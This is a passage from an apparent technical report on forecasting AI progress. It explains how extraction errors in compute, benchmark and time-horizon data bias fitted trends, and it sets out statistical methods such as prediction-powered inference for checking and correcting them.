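The forecast based on the cluster dataset is the clearest documented case of a forecast built on documents that a program found. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the performance of the leading clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. They extended the trends from xAI's Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, to June 2030, when the leading cluster would have about 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

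Besides checking the entries by hand, they compared their power estimates with figures published by some owners and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the two rise together, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true value. They also warn that their opening dates are often a few weeks or months late, because they usually had to use the date of the first public report.

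FutureSearch goes further and has agents do both the research and the forecasting. In tests from June to August 2026, it gave agents 2,386 questions with known answers and a stored copy of web pages to search. Its own best system had a Brier score of 0.112 on the 2,015 yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

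This checks only the final forecast, so an agent can collect a wrong figure and still give a high probability to something that happens. Deep Research Bench checks the data more directly, because people worked out the correct answers in advance. *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard* (Bosse, 2025) reports that ChatGPT with o3 beat every other commercial research tool in May 2025, including OpenAI's own Deep Research. So a product designed for long research reports was not the best choice for collecting data, at least at that time.

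## How extraction errors change a fitted trend

A forecaster can rarely correct every wrong cell in a table that a program or agent compiled. The effect of the remaining errors on the trend depends on where they fall in the series and whether they follow a pattern, so the average error rate is a poor guide to it.

### One wrong value out of five

Take five invented models, released a year apart from 2021 to 2025, whose training compute has base-10 logarithms of 23.0, 23.7, 24.4, 25.1 and 25.8. They lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of 5 times a year. Forecasters usually fit such a line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope is then

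b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ and yᵢ are the date and value of each point, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. The five dates are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the middle, so the bottom of the fraction is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If one value is wrong by e, the slope changes by

Δb = e × (tᵢ − t̄) / 10

and the average height of the line changes by e / 5.

Suppose a program mixes up two units and records one model's compute a thousand times too low, so that e = −3. If the error is in the 2025 model's compute, the slope changes by −3 × 2 / 10 = −0.6, from 0.7 to 0.1. The same error for the 2023 model leaves the slope at 0.7 but lowers the whole line by 0.6. The last column of the table gives the time from 2025 until the fitted line reaches 10^28.8 FLOP, a thousand times the 2025 model's true compute.

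| Model with the error | Slope | Growth per year | Years until 10^28.8 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 5 times | 4.3 |
| 2021 | 1.3 | 20 times | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 10 times | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 0.7 | 5 times | 5.1 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 10.5 |
| 2025 | 0.1 | 1.3 times | 48 |

Each of the five faulty datasets has one wrong value out of five, so they would all get the same precision score. Even the error in 2023 lowers the line enough that it reaches the threshold ten months late.

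Errors at the ends of the series are also harder to spot. When the 2023 value is wrong, it lies 2.4 orders of magnitude below the fitted line and the other four points lie 0.6 above it, so the error is obvious. When the 2025 value is wrong, it pulls the line towards itself and lies only 1.2 orders of magnitude below it. The correct 2024 value lies 1.2 above the line, so looking for the point farthest from the line wouldn't show which of the two is wrong.

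An error changes the slope less in a longer series. With n models at yearly intervals, an error e in the last one changes the slope by 6e / (n(n + 1)). The thousandfold slip would lower a slope of 0.7 to 0.54 with ten models and to 0.66 with twenty.

Epoch AI lists 13 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026, and a least-squares line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year. A 3-point error in the score of the earliest model, OpenAI's o1-mini, would change the slope by 0.9 points a year. The same error in the score of GPT-5 Pro, near the middle of the period, would change it by less than 0.1.

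### Random errors in the values

If the errors in the values are random, average zero and don't depend on the date, they don't bias the slope. Some fits will come out too steep and others too flat, but the average over many datasets is right. The standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one value. For the five models, this is σ divided by √10, or 3.16.

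Suppose all five models have Epoch AI's "Confident" label, which means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way (0.48 orders of magnitude). If the errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the slope is 0.55 to 0.85 orders of magnitude per year, or 3.5x to 7.1x annual growth. With the "Speculative" label, the slope's interval is 0.23 to 1.17, or 1.7x to 15x annual growth. Four Confident models in each year would halve the width of the slope's Confident interval, giving 4.2x to 6x annual growth.

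This is the kind of error that Sevilla and colleagues' repeated fits allow for.

### Errors in the dates

Random errors in the dates do bias the slope, and always towards zero. They spread the points sideways, so the same growth in compute appears to take longer. With many models, the fitted slope is approximately

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + D)

where V is the variance of the true dates and D is the variance of the date errors. Models spread evenly over five yearly dates have a V of 2. If the date errors have a standard deviation of half a year, D is 0.25 and the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.62, or from 5 to 4.2 times a year. Over only three yearly dates, V is 0.67 and the slope falls to 0.51, or 3.2 times a year. Date errors are therefore most damaging when a forecaster fits a line only to the last few years to see whether progress has sped up.

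This formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true dates, but rounding errors depend on them. Epoch AI enters 1 July when a source gives only the year. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the true dates average to the recorded one, and the slope stays unbiased, as it does with random errors in the values. Entering 1 January would make these dates half a year too early on average.

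A constant delay doesn't change the slope either. If every date is three months late, the projected date is also three months late. But if the delay grows over time, the slope falls even without random error. A delay that grows by a tenth of a year each year stretches the time axis by 10% and reduces a slope of 0.7 to 0.64.

### Errors that grow with time

If an error in the value grows by d orders of magnitude a year, the fitted slope changes from b to b + d. If d is 0.1, a slope of 0.7 becomes 0.8, and the estimated growth rises from 5 to 6.3 times a year.

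Adding more records with the same drift doesn't correct the growth rate. In the running example, the recorded values would be 23.0, 23.8, 24.6, 25.4 and 26.2, which lie exactly on a straight line, so nothing in the data would look wrong. The largest error, in 2025, is a factor of 2.5, which is within the factor of 3 that the Confident label allows. The label could therefore be correct for every record while the growth rate was wrong.

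The average error here is 0.2 orders of magnitude. The thousandfold error in 2023 gave a larger average error, 0.6, but left the slope unchanged.

Drift often starts with a convention or an assumption that suits only part of the period. If all five papers counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two, every value would be halved and the slope would stay the same. If only the 2021 and 2022 papers counted this way, the slope would rise to 0.79, or growth of 6.2 times a year.

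Assuming a fixed utilisation rate can bias the trend in the other direction. If the true rate rose from 30% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and the program used 40% throughout, it would overestimate the 2021 model's compute by a third and underestimate the 2025 model's by a fifth, so growth would look too slow. If early papers omit GPU counts more often than later ones, setting missing counts to one makes growth look too fast.

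### Missing models

Missing data have a similar effect. If whether a model is missing depends only on its date, the slope stays unbiased. Without the 2025 model, for example, the other four still lie on a line with a slope of 0.7. But the forecast is less precise, because the denominator of the slope formula falls from 10 to 5, which makes the interval 41% wider for the same random error. The projection also has to extend a year further.

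To see what happens when absence depends on the value, suppose each year has two models, one 0.5 orders of magnitude above the line and one 0.5 below, and the forecaster fits a line to the yearly averages. What happens to the slope depends on which models are missing:

| Missing models | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The larger model in every year | 0.7 | 5 times |
| The larger model in 2024 and 2025 | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
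| Every model below 10^23 FLOP | 0.6 | 4 times |
| Every model above 10^26 FLOP | 0.6 | 4 times |

Leaving out the larger model every year lowers the fitted line without changing its slope. The slope changes when the omissions start partway through the period, for example because developers stop publishing details of their largest models.

A fixed cut-off on model size flattens the trend. A minimum removes the small 2021 model and raises that year's average, while a maximum removes the large 2025 model and lowers that year's average. Applying both would reduce the slope to 0.5.

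Filtering by quality can have the same effect. A forecaster who leaves out Speculative records will drop GPT-4 and perhaps other large models whose developers disclosed little. This leaves more accurate values but may not make the fitted trend more accurate.

### Trends fitted to record-holders

Many forecasts use only the models that set a record, which favours models whose compute or score is overestimated. Suppose 20 models have the same compute, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. Even if the estimates are unbiased as a group, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. That is 0.37 orders of magnitude too high, or about 2.4 times the true compute.

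If the number of candidates is the same every year, the overstatement is roughly constant and raises the line without changing its slope. But the number of published models has grown. With 5 candidates, the highest estimate is on average 1.7 times too high, and with 100 it is 3.2 times too high. If the number rose from 5 to 100 over the five years, the slope would increase by about 0.07, bringing the fitted growth to 5.9 times a year. Real models aren't all equal, and the effect is smaller when one is clearly ahead.

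Large errors don't cancel out in a record series either. A model entered a thousand times too low drops out of the series, but one entered a thousand times too high becomes the record. At growth of 5 times a year, correctly entered models take 4.3 years to beat it.

The record-holders on the ECI often have similar scores. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it. Their 90% intervals extend about 3 points either way. If the four models were equally capable and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average, equivalent to seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the index compares the models on many of the same benchmarks, so the effect should be smaller.

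### Errors near a benchmark's ceiling

Before fitting a line to test scores, forecasters often convert them to a scale without a limit, usually the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. An error of a given size changes the logit more as the score approaches 0% or 100%, and the change has no upper limit. Recording 49% instead of 50% changes the logit by 0.04, but recording 97% instead of 98% changes it by 0.42, about ten times as much. Recording 99% instead of 98% changes it by 0.70.

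The ECI uses the same curve. According to Epoch AI, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Solving for C gives D + logit(score) / α, so an error in the score has a larger effect on benchmarks with a shallow slope. Epoch AI gives two examples with the same difficulty: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The table shows how much a score recorded one percentage point too low would change the estimate of capability if that benchmark were the only evidence.

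| True score | Change in logit | Change in ECI from ARC-AGI | Change in ECI from WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 98% | 0.42 | 2.0 points | 5.2 points |

At 14 points a year, the value at the bottom right is equivalent to more than four months of progress.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the same problem with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The post warns against relying on its specific curves, and its calculation uses the same noise level for every score on a given benchmark.

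Random variation between test runs is usually smaller near the ceiling. Epoch AI's current model allows for this by setting the standard deviation of a score to

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. Under this rule the uncertainty of 4 points would be about 1.7. But a misread digit doesn't get smaller near the ceiling, so extraction errors there can exceed the noise that the model expects.

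### From a slope to a date

At a slope of b orders of magnitude per year, closing a gap of G orders of magnitude takes G / b years. Three orders of magnitude take 4.3 years at a slope of 0.7 and 5 years at 0.6, so underestimating the slope by 0.1 delays the projected date by almost nine months. For six orders of magnitude, the delay is 17 months.

Underestimating the slope shifts the date more than overestimating it by the same amount. At 0.8 orders of magnitude per year, the same three orders of magnitude take 3.75 years, which is only about six and a half months less than at 0.7. A symmetrical interval for the slope therefore gives an asymmetrical interval for the date, which extends further on the late side than on the early side.

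If only the height of the fitted line is wrong, the predicted date of crossing a threshold shifts by the height error divided by the slope, however far away the threshold is. This error may matter more than an error in the slope when the threshold is near, but over a decade the slope error matters far more.

### How METR handles these errors

METR's time horizons combine the success rates of AI agents with the times people took on the same tasks, so errors can come from the tasks, the human times or the agents' runs. Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their trend line by resampling. They drew task families at random, then tasks within those families, then individual runs, and refitted the line. Over 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the doubling times ranged from 166 to 240 days.

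All the models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy sample raises every model's time horizon together. The choice of tasks therefore makes each horizon uncertain but has less effect on the differences between models. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's time horizon.

Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so the height of the trend line depends heavily on whose times are used. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor would shift the line without changing its slope. If every time horizon were ten times too long, the one-month threshold would arrive 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or just under two years at 207 days per doubling.

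An error that depends on task difficulty is worse. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. SWE-bench's time labels are estimates by annotators, who underestimated how long contractors take on the easiest tasks. This lowers the time horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, and since weaker models are usually older, the trend becomes steeper. Kwa and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but it is unclear how much of the difference it accounts for.

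They also tested how different errors would change the forecast date for a one-month horizon. In one test they multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied. In others they resampled the models or changed the settings of the fit. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The discussion section gives that interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but the introduction gives the later limit as mid-2031. A program that extracted the forecast could copy either end date.

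A rough calculation shows how much of that range comes from the slope. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, so a horizon of one working month was 6.5 doublings away. Those doublings would take 3 years at 166 days each and 4.3 years at 240 days each.

### Epoch AI's Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and compare models directly. The Bayesian model jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise. It produces a range of plausible values for each of these, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval for each AI model's capability.

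The direct comparisons are useful for a series of record-holders, which would normally show each ranking as settled. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, which is less than four weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

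Because the statistical model estimates noise separately for each benchmark, a benchmark with many random extraction errors should get a higher noise level and less influence. If all AI models' scores on a benchmark are shifted by a similar amount on the logit scale, the benchmark will appear easier or harder than it is, with little effect on estimated capability. But if only the newest models' scores are too high, for example because developers tested them with better harnesses, the formula has no term to separate this from real progress.

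Epoch AI also sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A mistake in either model's scores could therefore affect the whole trend. If it made the measured gap between them 10% too small, converting that gap to 20 points would stretch all the other gaps by 11%, and a rise of 14 points a year would become 15.6.

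Perfect scores are also a problem, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Epoch AI replaces scores above 99.9% with 99.9% and scores below 0.1% with 0.1%. The logit is 6.9 at 99.9% but 4.6 at 99%, and on ARC-AGI alone that difference would amount to 11 ECI points. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still affects the index.

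Epoch AI also leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models that the benchmarks measure poorly, but it also means that whether a model is included depends partly on how capable it is. A new model that scores above 90% on most of the tests may not qualify until it has results on harder ones, so the trend could be missing some of the most capable models for a while.

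The Bayesian model doesn't use release dates, so a wrong date doesn't change an AI model's score. It affects only the trend line that a forecaster fits afterwards, and the intervals for the scores don't include that error.

### When the trend itself changes

All these methods estimate how well a line fits past data. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, neither of which their sensitivity analysis includes. They expect that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend, while limits on compute could slow it.

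The period Kwa and colleagues chose for the fit already made a large difference. If progress followed the trend of 2024 and 2025 alone, models would reach a one-month horizon around 2027, about two years before the central estimate from the full series, a gap as large as the whole 80% interval. They have little confidence in the shorter trend because it includes only seven frontier models.

Accurate ECI data can still produce a forecast that is far off. Epoch AI found that the best models without a reasoning feature improved by 6 points a year, less than half the frontier's rate since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June 2024 would have given about 142 points for June 2026, but the actual record was 162.5. The 20-point difference is more than six times the roughly 3-point margin on that record.

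Trends can slow just as abruptly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have overestimated the additions by a factor of almost six, even with a perfect count of the chips.

At the end of a series, it's hard to tell whether a surprising value is an error, ordinary noise or a new trend. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record set by GPT-6 Astra. The score was higher than expected from the trend before Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Adding both models' scores to the 13 earlier records raises the fitted slope from 14.2 to about 16 points a year, and about half of that increase comes from Fable 5.2. The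 calculation is rough because the new scores use the Bayesian method and the older ones don't.

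## Checking extracted data and correcting the trend

A forecaster can check whether extraction errors change over time by having people read a random sample of documents from each year. The forecaster can then use the same sample to estimate how much the remaining errors bias the trend's slope, and subtract that bias.

### The steps and the reason for each

The forecaster should choose the definitions, the model and the sample before looking at the trend, because someone who has already seen the trend may make choices that support it.

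1. Write a definition of every field. It should settle, for example, whether parameters include embeddings, whether "GPU" means a card or a processor die, and which release date counts. Otherwise the people and the model may answer different questions. Chen and colleagues held a pilot round and revised their guidelines before two people labelled GPU details independently.
2. Fix one model version, one prompt and one group of settings for all years. A change partway through can look like a change in the trend.
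3. Draw a random sample from each year and have two people label it without seeing the model's answers. Random selection lets the sample represent the papers that nobody reads, and the second person catches some of the first one's mistakes.
4. Score each field, then the whole record. The field scores show where the program needs work, and the record score shows how many rows are fit to use.
5. Store the provenance of each value: the version of the document, the table cell or passage, the date of access, and the model and prompt. A checker can then settle a doubtful value by reading one passage.
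6. Run range and unit checks on all records. People can read only a sample, but a program can test every row for a score above 100% or a release date in the future.
7. Calculate training compute in two ways wherever the paper gives enough detail. If the results are far apart, at least one input or assumption is wrong.
8. Check the most influential points by hand. To find them, refit the line with each point left out in turn and see how much the slope changes. Points near the ends of the series need checking even if they lie close to the line.

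A single formula can test the units and compare two compute estimates at once:

implied utilisation = (6 × parameters × training tokens) / (GPU hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

For Llama 2 70B, the published figures give a utilization of 43.5%, within the usual range of 30% to 50% for a large training run. A program that copied the GPU hours for all four sizes of Llama 2 would get 23%, which is below that range. A program that entered the 1,728 wall-clock hours as GPU hours would get 43,300%, which is impossible.

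The formula misses errors that affect both estimates equally. When a paper describes only fine-tuning, its token count and its GPU hours both leave out the original training, so the implied utilisation looks normal even though the estimate of total compute is far too low.

### Why one model should process every year

Suppose 10% of papers mention some practice in every year. An older model finds 90% of them and leaves out 95% of the other papers. A newer model also finds 90% but leaves out 99% of the others. The older model would give a share of 13.5% and the newer one 9.9%. A forecaster who used the older model for 2024 and the newer one for 2025 would see an apparent decline of about 27%, even though the true share stayed at 10% and the extraction improved.

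Developers withdraw and replace hosted models, so anyone who extends a dataset for several years will eventually have to switch models. The safest solution is to rerun the extraction for every year with the new model. If that costs too much, the forecaster can run both models on the same sample of papers from each year and measure the difference.

Using two models to check each other is less informative than it seems, because shared errors can make the models agree more often while making the values they agree on less reliable. Suppose each model gets 900 out of 1,000 values right. If their errors are independent, they are both right about 810 times and both wrong about 10 times. Even if they give the same wrong value in all 10 cases, they agree on about 820 values, and only 1.2% of those are wrong. If instead 60 of each model's 100 errors are the same, for example because both take a number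 from the appendix, they agree on 920 values, and 60 of those, or 6.5%, are wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models fail in similar ways. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a benchmark of data extraction for medical research, found that all the models it tested had high precision but left out key information. They may have left out different items, but a model that tends to omit information is a poor check for another model's omissions. Prompts written for the task worked best and raised recall by up to 15%.

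Running one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, a 2025 study of public health reviews, repeated each extraction ten times to measure reliability and tested accuracy separately against human extractions.

### What a small sample can prove

An error rate from a sample needs an interval. For small samples with few errors, a suitable one is the Wilson interval:

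(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of rows and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies it to Epoch AI's number-format check and to three invented checks.

| Errors in the sample | Observed error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 0% | 0% to 26% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 8 of 194 (Epoch AI) | 4.1% | 2.1% to 7.9% |
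| 60 of 1,500 | 4.0% | 3.1% to 5.1% |

Epoch AI's sample is large enough to show that most labels were right, but not that the error rate stayed constant. The 194 rows average about 11 a year from 2008 to 2025, and a year with 11 rows and no errors could still have a true error rate of 26%. Comparing the earlier and later halves of the period helps only a little. If they had 2 and 6 errors respectively, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The interval also assumes a random sample, but Epoch AI says only that the rows cover a subset of the models.

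For the benchmark results in LLMEvalDB, Park and colleagues reported the accuracy of six separate fields. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of fully correct records is the product of the six:

0.95 × 1.00 × 0.863 × 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.988 = 0.77

The true share of fully correct records would be higher if errors cluster in the same records. Sampling error matters more here than assuming that errors are independent. If 31 of the 40 records (77.5%) were fully correct, the 95% interval would run from 62% to 88%.

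The product also depends on which fields the forecaster needs. Leaving out the prompting method and the number of worked examples raises it to 94%, but the record then lacks some of the test conditions.

Human labels are uncertain too. The two students who checked LLMEvalDB had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 on whether the extracted fields were right, so some of their disagreements were more than clerical errors. Chen and colleagues' labellers reached 0.94 on the simpler question of whether a paper contained valid evidence of GPU use.

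### Subtracting the average error

Once people have labelled a random sample, a forecaster can use it to correct the result for all the papers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For an average, it takes the model's mean over all papers and subtracts the model's average error in the labelled sample:

corrected mean = mean of the model's values, all papers − mean of (model's value − human value), labelled papers

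Suppose a model classifies 1,000 papers and puts 30% of them in a category, for a mean of 0.30. People then read another 100 papers, drawn at random from the same source. The model puts 30 of these in the category and the people put 26, so the people's mean is 0.04 lower. The corrected mean is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

The 95% interval allows for sampling error in both parts:

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) / n + variance of the model's values / N)

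Here n is 100 and N is 1,000. If the model wrongly included 6 of the labelled papers and missed 2, the two variances are 0.078 and 0.21.

| Estimate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 papers | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| People alone, 100 papers | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Model's result after correction | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.32 |

The model's own interval is the narrowest because it doesn't account for the model's errors. The corrected interval is narrower than the one from hand labels alone, which would need almost 200 hand-read papers to match it. The corrected interval still includes the model's original figure of 0.30, so these 100 papers don't prove that figure was too high.

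This correction works for quantities such as the logarithm of training compute as well as for categories, because it needs only the difference between the two values. The earlier correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, works only for categories.

### Correcting a slope

For a trend line, the same method subtracts one slope from another:

corrected slope = slope of the model's values against date, all papers − slope of (model's value − human value) against date, labelled papers

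The corrected slope is the slope of the extracted values minus the slope of the extraction error. Suppose the compute values that a program extracted for 1,000 models rise by 0.80 orders of magnitude a year, and the error in a labelled sample of 100 models rises by 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. The corrected slope is then 0.70, so the estimated annual growth factor falls from 6.3 to 5.

The standard error of the corrected slope is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two slopes. Suppose both samples are spread evenly over five yearly dates, and the standard deviation around the fitted line is 1 order of magnitude for the extracted values and 0.3 for the errors. The 95% interval for the corrected slope is then 0.64 to 0.76 orders of magnitude per year, or 4.4- to 5.8-fold annual growth. The interval from the hand labels alone would be 0.56 to 0.84, or 3.6- to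 6.9-fold annual growth.

This calculation requires labelled papers from different years. A hundred labels from 2025 would give a good estimate of the average error in that year, but wouldn't show how the error changes over time.

The method makes no assumptions about how the model produces its values, but in its basic form it requires the labelled and unlabelled papers to come from the same distribution, which random selection ensures. The model must also be independent of the labelled papers. If the forecaster improved the prompt by testing it on those 100 papers, the model's error will probably be smaller on them than on the other papers, so the forecaster needs a separate set for developing the prompt.

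The usual intervals rely on a normal approximation, which works badly when errors are rare and huge. If 1 record in 200 is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The correction would then not account for these errors, and the interval would be too narrow. The forecaster therefore still needs to run range checks on every record, and should apply the same fixes to the labelled and unlabelled records before estimating the correction.

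The correction applies only to values in the dataset, so it can't add models that the search missed or figures that papers left out. It also works better for large populations of models than for series of record-holders, where the trend line may depend on only a dozen models. People can check every value in a series that short.

### Choosing which papers people read

A forecaster may want to label more papers from the first and last years, since those matter most for the slope. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a method that allows this, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each paper's value with

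pseudo-value = prediction + (R / π) × (human value − prediction)

where R is 1 if people read the paper and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the paper would be chosen for reading. The prediction comes from a second statistical model, which uses the language model's label and any other useful information about the paper. The labelled papers are divided into groups, and the prediction for each group comes from a model trained on the others.

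Suppose people read one paper in ten at random, so π is 0.1, and the prediction for a paper outside the category is 0.3. If nobody reads the paper, its pseudo-value is 0.3. If someone does, its pseudo-value is 0.3 + 10 × (0 − 0.3) = −2.7. Neither number makes sense for a single paper, but the average over many such papers is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−2.7) = 0, the correct value for papers outside the category. The forecaster then fits the trend line to the pseudo-values.

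This works even if the language model's labels are badly biased. The forecaster must know π for every paper, and π must be above zero. They could read half the papers from 2020 and 2025 and one in twenty from the years between, but the guarantee would no longer hold if they read none from 2022.

The method corrects errors in the quantity on the vertical axis. It was not designed for errors in a variable used to explain that quantity, such as the release date, so dates need their own check. It also assumes that all the papers are available when people choose the sample to label. A forecaster who adds new papers every month should label some of those too.

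### When the correction gains little

Skipping the correction is risky even when accuracy is high. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. But a valid correction doesn't always give a much better estimate than the hand labels it relies on would give alone.

Egami and colleagues compared how well the options estimated how common a category was in sets of about 500 texts, with people labelling 100 in each. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of the sets.

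| Category | Language model's accuracy | Error, model alone | Error, hand labels alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction reduced the error by about 14% for the two more accurate sets and by 2% to 3% for the others. For emotion, the uncorrected result was slightly closer to the truth on average, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. The language model was an open one from 2023. A current model should be more accurate and so allow a larger gain.

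Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar range in other sciences. They needed 316 labels with the correction and 799 without it to detect a link between two properties of proteins, and 764 instead of 900 for a question about gene expression. In all their applications, treating the predictions as true values gave intervals that missed the right answer.

The basic version of prediction-powered inference can be less precise than hand labels alone. If the model in the 1,000-paper example had wrongly included 15 of the 100 labelled papers and missed 11, the average error would still be 0.04. But the corrected interval would be 0.26 ± 0.10, compared with ± 0.09 for the hand labels, because a model with 74% accuracy would add more uncertainty than it removed.

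### How the prompt and model can change the conclusion

If a forecaster tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives the most plausible trend, the result depends partly on that choice. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They use "hacking" to mean producing a false result, deliberately or by accident, through the choice of model, prompt or settings.

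One study repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as judging the political leaning of a text, with 18 models and several prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

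The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. It ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some kinds of political classification. On one task, even some labels with a high F1 of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Errors in the size of an effect matter more to a forecaster than whether the effect is statistically significant. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

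Among hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4%. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. The type of prompt had almost no effect on the average risk of a wrong conclusion. In a statistical analysis of that risk, adding examples and writing longer instructions together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation, and accuracy for 7.7%. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but a change of wording could reverse a particular result. The analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, so most of what determines a wrong conclusion remains unknown.

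Some of the wrong conclusions came from borderline cases, where changing a few labels can change the result. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the risk of a false positive approached 70%. But Baumann and colleagues also found many wrong conclusions far from that threshold. On several tasks, model errors distorted the conclusions more than the same amount of random error would have, which suggests that the errors differed between the groups.

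Their results also weaken the case for statistical correction. Combining model labels with a few human ones, without correction, gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected combination did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used a model.

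This is consistent with Egami and colleagues' finding that correction can reduce the error, because the benefit depends on how accurate the model is for the task. A forecaster can calculate the slope with and without the model's values and compare the intervals. If they are about equally wide, the result from the hand-labelled data alone is simpler to defend.

The tasks required more subjective judgement than copying a GPU count, and the newest models tested date from 2025, so the 31% is not an estimate for a current compute dataset. It is still worth following Baumann and colleagues' recommendation to choose the models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. For a trend, that means processing every year's papers with each combination of model and prompt and publishing all the slopes. If the slopes range from 0.5 to 0.9, the choice of prompt or model matters more than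 the interval around any single line.

### Evidence from medical reviews

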